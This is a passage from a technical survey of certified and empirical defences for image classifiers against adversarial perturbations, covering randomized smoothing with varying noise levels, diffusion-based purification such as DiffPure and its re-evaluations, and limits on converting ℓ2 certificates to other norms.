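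On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with N = 1,000, APNDC certified 46.3% at radius 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0. DensePure, with a small network and no extra data, reached 35.4% and 18.6% at the same radii. One-step denoising reached 37.5% at radius 0.25, slightly better than DensePure. These figures are not comparable with those for full-sized photographs, because a radius of 1.0 on a 64 by 64 picture corresponds to 4.0 on a 256 by 256 picture that the defender shrinks by averaging pixels.

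### Why each image cannot simply have its own noise level

A single noise level σ does not suit every image. An image that the classifier recognises easily could tolerate heavy noise and have a large certified radius, while a borderline one needs light noise to be classified correctly. Several groups therefore searched for the σ that gave each test image the largest radius and applied the standard formula with that σ. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that radii computed this way are not valid certificates.

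Their counterexample is a base classifier on the plane that returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At a point 50 units from the origin, the computed radius keeps growing as the noise level σ increases. With σ = 20, only about one noisy copy in 18,000 lands inside the circle, and the formula gives a radius of about 77, which covers the origin. But if the search for σ at the origin starts from 0.25, it ends at a small value, nearly all noisy copies stay inside the circle, and the prediction is 1 instead of the certified 0.

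The standard proof assumes that the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the altered image have distributions with the same shape and spread. If σ differs between the two images, one distribution is wider, and the worst-case base classifier separates them with a sphere instead of a flat boundary.

This separation is easy in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ2 norm of the noise is almost always between 26.5 and 29 at σ = 0.5, and between 24 and 26 at σ = 0.45. Consider a base classifier that returns A when its input is at an ℓ2 distance of more than 26.3 from a particular picture, and B otherwise. At σ = 0.5 it returns A for practically every noisy copy of that picture, which suggests a radius of nearly 2. If an invisible change to the picture makes the defence switch to σ = 0.45, the classifier returns B for practically every copy.

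Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far the noise level σ can fall before certification becomes impossible, even for an arbitrarily small perturbation. With pA = 0.999, the lower noise level has to be at least 90.8% of the original on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. Certifying a non-negligible radius requires the two levels to be even closer. Searching for σ separately for each image does not guarantee that the levels will be this close.

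They also derived a valid certificate for a σ that changes slowly enough. If the defender proves that the logarithm of σ changes by at most r per unit of distance, it is enough to check the two most extreme noise levels, σe^(−rR) and σe^(rR), at each distance R from the image. The certified radius extends as far as both checks succeed.

In the experiments, the noise level σ depended on the average distance to the 20 nearest training images, with r = 0.01 or 0.02, so σ could change by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance. Varying σ improved certified accuracy at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lowered it at 0.50, and the differences in ordinary accuracy were not significant. Certification took at most a third longer on CIFAR-10. Numerical problems prevented the method's use on ImageNet.

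Motasem Alfarra and colleagues, whose original method was among those with invalid radii, later tried to fix it by adding a memory that stores each certified ball and gives every later input inside it the same label. This prevents contradictions within one session, but the labels then depend on the order in which images arrive, and two devices with different histories can give the same image different labels. Súkeník and colleagues add that such a scheme could give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5 without overlap because the test images are so far apart, so the radii would not measure the classifier's robustness.

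### Paying for adaptation with a privacy budget

A valid design can adapt to the image if it uses only noisy copies of the image and the certificate accounts for every copy used. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) does this with differential privacy, the theory behind PixelDP, but in a newer form that gives the same radius as the Neyman–Pearson proof for ordinary smoothing.

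The defender looks at the image k times, adding fresh Gaussian noise with level σ_i at look i. Each look uses up 1/σ_i² of a budget, and the whole sequence is worth a single look at the noise level

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)

The certified radius is then the usual one for the combined σ. For example, two noisy observations of the input at a noise level of 0.71 are equivalent to one at 0.5. The defender can use the result of the first observation to decide how to make the second. This adaptation does not weaken the guarantee, because averaging two independent observations would give the same σ.

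This avoids the earlier failure because the choice is based on a noisy version of the image. A small perturbation barely changes the probability distribution of that noisy version, so it barely changes the probability of each possible choice. When σ is found by searching on the image itself, a tiny change to the image can lead to a completely different σ.

Lyu and colleagues used two noisy looks at the image to defend against ℓ∞ attacks. A network uses the first look to predict a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel value, that is meant to hide irrelevant areas. The defender multiplies the image by this mask before the second look. If the mask keeps a quarter of the image and blacks out the rest, an attacker who may change every pixel by a fixed amount can move the masked image only half as far in ℓ2 distance as the unmasked one. The second look can then use half the noise for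 the same share of the budget. An ℓ2 attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation in the visible quarter, so the mask would not reduce the noise needed against ℓ2 attacks.

The benefit depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures on larger background photographs and tested 200 of them with N = 50,000 and α = 0.05, a much higher failure probability than the usual 0.001. On 96 by 96 backgrounds at σ = 1.0, ordinary accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 41.3% for the best competing method. Without a background, the method beat standard smoothing by 1.3 points. In classifying whether a face has its mouth slightly open, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one brightness step, rose from 45.0% to 79.3% at σ = 0.5.

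Gains were much smaller on unmodified ImageNet photographs, from 48.9% to 50.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 and from 21.7% to 23.1% at 0.005. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the same accounting to ℓ2 attacks. It starts a diffusion model from pure noise and guides each step with another noisy copy of the image. A privacy filter keeps the total used across all steps within a fixed budget, even though earlier results affect how much each later step uses. The certificate depends on the total budget rather than the number of steps.

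### Certifying the choice of noise level

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses two smoothed models. The first is a noise estimator, which picks a noise level σ for the input image by a vote over noisy copies. The second is an ordinary smoothed classifier that uses this σ. The estimator is certified to pick the same σ for every image within some distance of the input, so the standard smoothing theorem applies to the classifier within that distance.

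The combined radius is the smaller of the estimator's radius and the classifier's radius. If the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with a radius of 0.8 and the classifier has a radius of 1.15, the defence certifies 0.8. In the circle counterexample, if the estimator chose different noise levels at the distant point and the origin, its certificate at the distant point could not reach the origin. The defence needs a second vote for every image, and the defender has to divide α between the two certificates because both must be valid.

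The cascade in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* chooses among several noise levels without a separate estimator. It starts at the highest noise level and returns a label if that label gets more than half of the votes. Otherwise, it moves to the next lower level. One diffusion model can denoise at every level, but a difficult image requires a full vote at each one.

The radius at the noise level that produces the final label does not certify the cascade's output. Suppose the chow chow photograph gets 45% of the votes for "chow chow" and 35% for "Pomeranian" at σ = 1.0, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.5, where "chow chow" gets 90%. This gives a radius of 0.64. But a perturbation of norm 0.39 could raise "Pomeranian" above one half at σ = 1.0, and the cascade would then stop there with the wrong label. The paper's theorem therefore also bounds every rival label at the heavier noise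 levels and takes the smallest distance. Here, the cascade's certified radius is just under 0.39.

With that correction, the certificate covers the combined output of an ideal cascade, which uses the exact probabilities at every level. A deployed cascade has to estimate them, and an undecided vote does more harm than in ordinary smoothing. At a distance of 0.38, the share for "chow chow" at σ = 0.5 may be as low as 70%. With that share, if the service used PREDICT with 100 votes, this level would abstain about one time in five. The cascade would then move to σ = 0.25, and the certificate does not cover the label it returns there.

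## Purification defences that carry no certificate

Most purifiers are not used with a certified vote, so the evidence for their robustness comes from tests against attacks. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, the best-known of these purifiers.

### DiffPure and its theorem

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier, and labels an image in three steps:

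1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, up to a chosen point t* in the diffusion model's schedule.
2. Run the full reverse process from t* back to zero.
3. Classify the result.

The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues often used a diffusion time of t* = 0.1, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. Under the standard schedule, this corresponds to a noise level σ of about 0.17 for pixel values in [0, 1].

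Let p_t and q_t be the distributions of clean and attacked images after the forward process has run to point t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. In their main theorem, Nie and colleagues prove that the divergence between p_t and q_t keeps shrinking as t grows, unless the two are already equal. They conclude that the noise gradually washes out adversarial perturbations.

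The theorem does not guarantee the correct label for any individual image. Suppose half of the clean pictures show dogs and half show lions, and an attacker swaps each dog picture with a different lion picture. The attacked population is then identical to the clean one, so the divergence is zero from the start, yet every picture gets the wrong label. This swap is much larger than any permitted perturbation, but the theorem does not limit the perturbation's size.

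The noise also does not hide a typical perturbation of a single image. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. With σ = 0.17, noisy copies of the clean and attacked pictures follow two distributions whose means are about ten standard deviations apart. An ideal test could tell which picture a noisy copy came from with less than one error in a million. Experiments are needed to determine whether the reverse process and the classifier ignore that difference.

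A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but like the similar bound for DiffSmooth, it is too loose to guarantee the predicted label. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, one term of the bound is at least 13, more than seven times the ℓ2 norm of the largest perturbation allowed by an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

### What is missing for a certificate

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise at a fixed level, so a defender could use it as the base classifier in randomised smoothing, as DensePure does with a similar process. On its own, DiffPure labels only one noisy copy of each input, so it has no set of votes from which to compute the lower bound on the top label's probability that a certificate requires.

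A small vote adds little. If ten noisy copies all got the same label, the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 would be 0.501 and the certified radius 0.003σ. Even 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.17 would certify a radius of only 0.65, well short of 1.74.

Some variants also lack the fixed noise that the smoothing theorem requires. GDMP (2022) guides each denoising step by comparing the image with the original input to keep the content from drifting, so the input influences the result without any added noise. MimicDiffusion (2024) starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. In both designs the output depends on more than a noisy copy of the input, so counting votes would not give the usual certified radius.

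### The case for purifying without a certificate

A purifier leaves the classifier unchanged and is not fitted to any one type of attack. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, fits the classifier to one type and often leaves it weak against others. Nie and colleagues compared the two defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255 and ℓ2 perturbations up to 1, and StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

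| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Training with a perceptual distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure was not trained on any of these three attacks but scored highest against each, although its lead over the model trained on StAdv was only about one point. With a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, it scored 70.6% against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained rival without extra data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 4/255, DiffPure scored 40.9% and the best such rival scored 37.9%.

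DiffPure tries to remove perturbations far larger than a certificate at the same noise level could cover, and it does not need thousands of noisy copies of each image. But Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it is too slow for real-time use and cannot defend against colour changes, so it does not protect against every unseen perturbation.

### How re-evaluation changed the scores

These scores depended on how well the attacks worked. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on 512 images. They calculated the gradients differently and used a 200-step gradient attack that averaged over 20 random purifications at each step. DiffPure's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 74.4% to 46.8%, while the best adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.0%.

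Later, *ADBM* (2024) combined earlier techniques into a more thorough attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, objected to judging a random defence by a single purification. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient code and reported both the share of 256 images for which every purification gives the correct label and the share for which the majority does. The table shows percentage accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, except in the third row, where the attack is ℓ2.

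| Study | Defence and data | Budget | Before | After | Scoring of the new result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.4 | 46.8 | Single purification |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.6 | 24.1 | Single purification |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 81.7 | 79.5 | Single purification |
| *ADBM* | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.3 | 45.8 | As in the study's own test |
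| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 22.7 | 10.2 | All of 10 correct |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, ImageNet | 4/255 | 44.4 | 29.7 | Majority of 8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | MimicDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.7 | 25.8 | Majority of 128 |

The fall from 22.7% to 10.2% isolates the effect of better gradients, because both figures come from the DiffHammer attack with the same scoring rule. But the scoring also changed in the MimicDiffusion and ImageNet rows. Requiring every purification to be correct would give 2.7% for MimicDiffusion and 12.1% for ImageNet.

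The ℓ2 result barely moved, probably because the budget of 0.5 is much smaller than the distance of 1.74 that an 8/255 perturbation can cover. Lee and Kim also found little change on ImageNet, where DiffPure with a ResNet-50 scored 38.7%, compared with the original 40.9%, but they used only 20 attack steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a diffusion purifier on ImageNet at the same budget. Accuracy fell from 46.9% with a 20-step attack to 35.3% with 200 steps and more averaging. The longer test took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images, which helps explain why early studies did not run it.

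One published comparison overstates the fall in DiffPure's score. Kassis and colleagues report lowering it from 62.1% to 48.1% with a single purification, but they take the first figure from Liu and colleagues, whose table gives 62.1% for a version of DiffPure with additional training. Plain DiffPure scored 56.0% in that table.

Kassis and colleagues then tested smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. They limited the size of these changes with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, instead of an ℓp norm. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to 0% on ImageNet with a vote over eight. An adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did no better, with 0.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They consider the changes imperceptible because earlier work had validated the same LPIPS threshold, but they did not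 run a new study with human viewers.

*TARO* (2026) repeated this test on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% both for DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and for one-step denoising. The second result does not contradict the certificates built on one-step denoising, because the attack had no ℓ2 limit. *TARO* also reports that its purifier remains substantially more robust, but this result, like DiffPure's first scores, comes from the defence's own designers.

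### Why the first scores were too high

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* identifies two obstacles to testing these defences: their internal randomness and the computation needed for full gradients. The gradient has to pass back through dozens of runs of the diffusion model, and storing every intermediate result can take more memory than a graphics card has.

Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. When computing gradients, other designers treated the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. Lee and Kim got better attacks by differentiating directly through a shorter version of the purification process. Kassis and colleagues found that rounding sometimes caused even code meant to compute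 exact gradients to use slightly different time steps in the backward pass.

Guided purifiers also had a problem with gradients. The original input affects their result through both the noisy copy and the guide, but ordinary software did not compute gradients through the guide. MimicDiffusion uses only the guide, so its original test had no meaningful gradient. Lee and Kim had already found that guidance could be a weakness, even though it raised GDMP's accuracy on clean images. Under the older approximate attack, GDMP scored between 74% and 76% with or without guidance. Under direct gradients, it scored 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with one kind and 6.9% with another.

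Averaging each gradient over more random draws also strengthened the attack. Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy at 69.0% when the attacker used one draw per step and 56.0% with ten. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging can mislead too, because it mixes gradients from purifications that are easy to fool with those from purifications that are not.

Running the diffusion process for longer adds more noise, which can raise measured robustness partly by making gradients harder for an attacker to compute. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with a short diffusion process were vulnerable and those with a moderate one did better, and attributed this partly to gradients being easier to compute through a short process. Accuracy on clean images fell as the process grew longer.

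Testing only one purification per image also hides the risk of repeated attempts. If an altered image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications, the attack will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

### Removing the perturbation or avoiding it

Nie and colleagues attributed DiffPure's robustness mainly to removing the perturbation, although their results suggested that randomness mattered. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness is the main source of robustness and that the purifier may be poor at removing perturbations.

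To separate the two explanations, researchers gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use. One purifier used random noise in both the forward and reverse processes, and another used it only in the forward process. If forward noise removes the perturbation's effect, both purifiers should respond similarly when the attacker knows that noise. The forward-only purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the other kept a large part until the attacker also knew its reverse-process noise.

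This is good evidence that DiffPure's measured robustness depends on random draws the attacker cannot predict. Randomised smoothing also relies on secret draws, so this is not a break under the usual threat model. Unlike DiffPure, however, smoothing has a theorem that bounds the effect of a perturbation.

The contribution of the reverse noise is less clear than the original comparison suggested. With direct gradients and 100 noising steps, Lee and Kim measured 44.8% for a random reverse process and 37.2% for a deterministic one. With 200 steps, the random process scored 50.4% and the deterministic one 51.3%. Both still used random noise in the forward process, so these results do not rule out the explanation based on randomness, but they make it doubtful that adding noise in the reverse process always helps.

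Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffPure's diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations along with ordinary noise. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1%, and from 48.9% to 55.8% under a longer attack. The fine-tuned model also did better when the attacker knew all the random numbers, so the gain did not come only from confusing the attacker. On ImageNet, the gain under the longer attack was only half a percentage point.

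Kassis and colleagues dispute a different assumption, that a diffusion model always returns natural images. They show mathematically that an attacker with the full gradient chooses an input that steers the whole purification process, including the diffusion model's errors, so the purifier itself may produce the misleading image. Their theorem describes what the attack optimises but does not prove that an attack within a given budget will succeed, so the evidence that DiffPure is weak still comes from the measurements.

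### Purifying without random draws

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, respond to these problems with a purifier that always returns the same output for the same input. It looks for a nearby image that a denoiser would leave almost unchanged. For a candidate image x and a denoiser D, the reconstruction error is

R(x) = (1/σ²) × average of ‖x − D(x + σε)‖²

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The method searches within a fixed distance of the incoming image for a candidate with a low R. It also requires R to stay low when the candidate changes slightly, because an isolated low value may be an error in the denoiser. The average uses a set of noise patterns that the designers fix in advance and reveal to the attacker.

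Hoang and colleagues prove that, as σ approaches zero and under further assumptions about the model, the search finds a local peak in the model's learned density of images. They expect classifiers to be more accurate near such peaks. But the theorem does not rule out that the peak nearest to an altered photograph of a chow chow is a picture of a lion. With fixed noise, there is also no random vote to count.

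A deterministic defence is easier to test, since one run per image gives its answer and resubmitting the image gains the attacker nothing. Hoang and colleagues report significant improvements over other purifiers against attackers who know everything about the defence. They describe accuracy under such attacks as a reliable lower bound. It can be a lower bound against attackers who know less, but a better attack with the same knowledge could still reduce it, particularly since the attack's gradient has to pass through the purifier's search.

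### Weaknesses that purifiers share

Keeping the purifier secret may offer little protection. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, created adversarial images against one diffusion purifier and submitted them unchanged to eight others, without using gradients or outputs from those eight. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an average of 80.4% of the attacks succeeded. Every system had classified all the test images correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate the result.

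The average does not describe diffusion purifiers alone, because it covers two simple filters and JPEG compression as well as five diffusion methods. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same classifier behind every purifier to isolate the purifier's effect, and the attacker knew this classifier. They point out that attacks made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers, so sharing a classifier was not enough to make an attack succeed against every purifier. An attacker who did not know the classifier might still do worse.

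Kassis and colleagues suggested that future purifiers could follow random processes that attackers cannot observe. The transfer results count against relying on this secrecy, because an attacker may not need to observe the hidden process if a public purifier has similar weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues raise the same concern about defences that switch randomly among several purifiers, and recommend deliberately designing the purifiers to have different weaknesses.

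## How far an ℓ2 certificate reaches to other perturbations

An ℓ2 certificate covers every pixel change with an ℓ2 norm below the certified radius, whatever algorithm produced it, whereas a purifier's measured score applies only to the attacks used to test it. How much protection the certificate gives in practice depends on how large familiar changes are in the ℓ2 norm.

### The size of familiar changes

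Turning one pixel from black to white raises its red, green and blue values by 1 each, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √3 ≈ 1.73. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 values, so turning it from black to white gives a norm of √75 ≈ 8.7. Brightening all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph by 0.01 gives 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9. The table compares a photograph of this size with a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values.

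| Change | CIFAR-10 picture | 224 by 224 photograph |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A 5 by 5 patch from black to white | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| Every value by one brightness step (1/255) | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Every value by 0.01 | 0.55 | 3.88 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

A certified radius of 0.5 covers none of these changes to the photograph. It does cover changing any 16,256 values (about 11%) by one brightness step, or all three values of one pixel by 73 steps. With σ = 1.0, diffusion denoised smoothing certified a radius of 1.73 for roughly a third of ImageNet photographs, so for those the guarantee covers one pixel turning from black to white. No photograph in those tests had a certificate large enough to cover the patch.

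### Converting between norms

Suppose an attacker may change each of d values by at most ε. The squared changes then add up to at most dε², so the ℓ2 norm is at most ε√d. This stays within an ℓ2 radius r as long as ε is no more than

r/√d

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r is also an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r/√d, where d is the number of input values. With r = 0.5, the ℓ∞ radius is about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. The usual test budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the certificate covers less than a third of the first and about a twelfth of the second. The ℓ2 radius alone cannot guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius, because changing every value by exactly r/√d already reaches the edge of the ℓ2 ball.

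An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet to cover the full test budgets. With 100,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 3.81σ, so the noise level σ would have to be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet.

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. The ℓp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. It includes the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms and approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. A certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm guarantees a radius in the ℓq norm of

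r × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1)

where 1/∞ counts as zero. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 thus guarantees an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, with no loss. In the other direction the loss is severe. On a 224 by 224 photograph, an ℓ1 radius of 4.0 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.01.

### Choosing a different noise

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, which suits the round ℓ2 ball. For ℓ1, uniform noise works better, drawing each change from a fixed range with equal probability. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used it to smooth ImageNet classifiers in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They certified 55% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 48% and 14% for the best earlier method. An ℓ1 radius of 4.0 covers one pixel turning from black to white, which has an ℓ1 norm of 3.

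For norms with p above 2, and ℓ∞ in particular, changing the noise helps very little. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit for noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof uses a base classifier that sums the values of a noisy copy of the image and picks a label by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Because random changes partly cancel, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, whereas an attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by εd. The ε needed to move the sum by a given number of standard deviations is therefore proportional to σ/√d, which shrinks as the image gets larger.

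For ℓ∞ the resulting limit is

radius ≤ σ/(2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

when pA is at least one half. Take a 224 by 224 photograph with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. No noise of this kind can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 2.3/255 from these probabilities, and Gaussian noise already certifies 0.76/255. The true limit is probably much closer to the Gaussian figure, because the formula allows for very unusual distributions of the total, while a sum of 150,528 ordinary random values is almost normally distributed.

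Uniform noise works very well for ℓ1 but far worse for ℓ∞, where its radius is always below 2√3 × σ/d, or 0.003/255 in the same example. Uniform noise is bounded, so when an attacker shifts every value slightly, at least one of the 150,528 noisy values is likely to fall outside its original range. The worst-case base classifier changes its label whenever this happens.

The bound for uniform noise holds for any split of the votes, but the general limit depends on pA and pB. A noise shape that the classifier handled more easily might therefore have recovered some of the loss. Kumar and colleagues tested this by retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier for each of several noise shapes. At a fixed standard deviation, the shape had almost no effect on how often the classifier labelled noisy copies correctly.

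### A limit for every smoothing distribution

Kumar and colleagues suggested that noise adapted to each input might do better. Yang and colleagues proved a result that covers this case as well, since it allows a completely different noise distribution for every image. It makes three assumptions:

- The certificate uses only the probability of the top label, and there are two labels.
- Whenever this probability exceeds one half by a set margin, the label stays the same within a radius ε.
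- For any two images at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares on the two.

The last condition excludes noise heavy enough to make all images look alike. If the margin is small enough relative to the difference in vote shares, ε can be at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ1 and ℓ2, this limit does not depend on the size of the image. For ℓ∞, the limit shrinks as 1/√d, and Gaussian noise matches it up to a constant factor. Current certificates for many labels treat the top two labels separately, so the limit applies to those certificates too.

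Under ℓ∞, changing every pixel value by 1 counts as no larger than changing a single value by 1. But the difference between the noise distributions grows at least roughly as √d when d values change. If each change has to be noticeable on its own, all of them together have a large effect, so only a small fraction of the combined change can be safe.

Yang and colleagues call the last condition very mild, but under ℓ∞ it also applies to two photographs that differ in a single pixel, which no useful classifier needs to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues' argument that larger images tolerate more noise could therefore still hold. If σ can grow in proportion to √d without changing the votes, the ℓ∞ radius stays constant. Such noise would hide a single-pixel difference and so break the condition, but it could leave the dog in the picture recognisable.

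Kumar and colleagues found some support for this in CIFAR-10 images downsampled to 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels. With the noise fixed at σ = 0.12, the larger versions were so much easier to classify under noise that their certified radii were larger even for p above 2. This advantage did not hold between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the typical ℓ2 radius at the same σ was not much larger on ImageNet. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so the same ℓ2 radius gives an ℓ∞ radius one-seventh as large. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, which makes it harder to classify at any resolution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

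More noise also lowers accuracy much more for some classes than for others, which average accuracy doesn't show. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at several noise levels. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy fell from 93% to 73% on the best class and from 68% to 21% on the worst, which was down to 10% at σ = 1.50. They attribute this to the shape of the classes. When other classes surround the region of images that the base classifier gives one label, heavier noise pushes more of the votes into the neighbouring classes, so the region shrinks. The average certified radius, counting wrong labels as zero, peaked at 0.51 with σ = 0.50 and had dropped to 0.32 at σ = 3.00.

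### Using a second vote

Yang and colleagues' limit applies only to certificates that use nothing but the top label's probability. They mention an existing algorithm that uses more information about the base classifier, but it is 100 times slower. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds one more number, the share of votes for the same label under a second noise distribution. On ImageNet, the second distribution is the original noise with the largest perturbations left out.

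In the ordinary proof, the worst case is a classifier whose flat boundary passes close to the image. In high dimensions, such a classifier makes errors almost as often on the restricted noise as on the full noise, so a nearly unanimous second vote rules it out. The defender then searches numerically for the worst classifier consistent with both votes, and the certified radius is the largest distance at which even that classifier keeps the label.

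Li and colleagues prove that the gain can be large in theory. Suppose the base classifier makes no errors within a ball around the image that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, and the defender smooths with a modified Gaussian that puts more of its noise close to the image. The certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d once d is large enough. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ, which does not depend on d. With σ = 0.5 this is about 2.6/255, nearly eight times the 0.33/255 that an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives on ImageNet.

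No finite sample can prove that a classifier makes no errors in the ball. Even a unanimous vote leaves a little uncertainty, which quickly suppressed the growth with √d in simulations by Li and colleagues. The next table shows certified accuracy in per cent on 1,000 ImageNet images. Both methods used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and double sampling split these equally between its two votes. Consistency training encourages similar outputs for different noisy copies of an image.

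| ℓ2 radius | Equivalent ℓ∞ radius | Noise training: one vote | Noise training: two votes | Consistency training: one vote | Consistency training: two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 22.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

Double sampling helped in every column, by up to five points, but even the largest radius covers only half of the usual ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, where an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 is enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy at that radius rose from 17.0% to 18.7%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training does as well or slightly better, which they attribute partly to training methods designed for the one-vote certificate. On a network trained for standard Gaussian noise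 but smoothed with the modified kind, the second vote roughly doubled the radius.

Other methods reduce d itself. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and uses the results to derive an ℓ2 certificate for the full image. It is unrelated to the 2025 method with a similar name.

### Tests outside the certified ball

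Fog, blur and patches usually fall outside any ℓ2 certificate, and rotations and text edits need separate certificates. For everything else outside the certified ℓ2 ball, a defender can only measure how the classifier performs. A good score is evidence about the kinds of change tested, but it does not guarantee the label of a new foggy photograph and is even weaker evidence about fog designed by an attacker.

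*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothed classifiers on standard sets of corrupted images, covering 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. It grouped the types by spatial frequency, or how quickly the change varies across the image. Random noise, pixelation and JPEG artefacts are high-frequency, blur and elastic warping are mid-frequency, and brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow are low-frequency.

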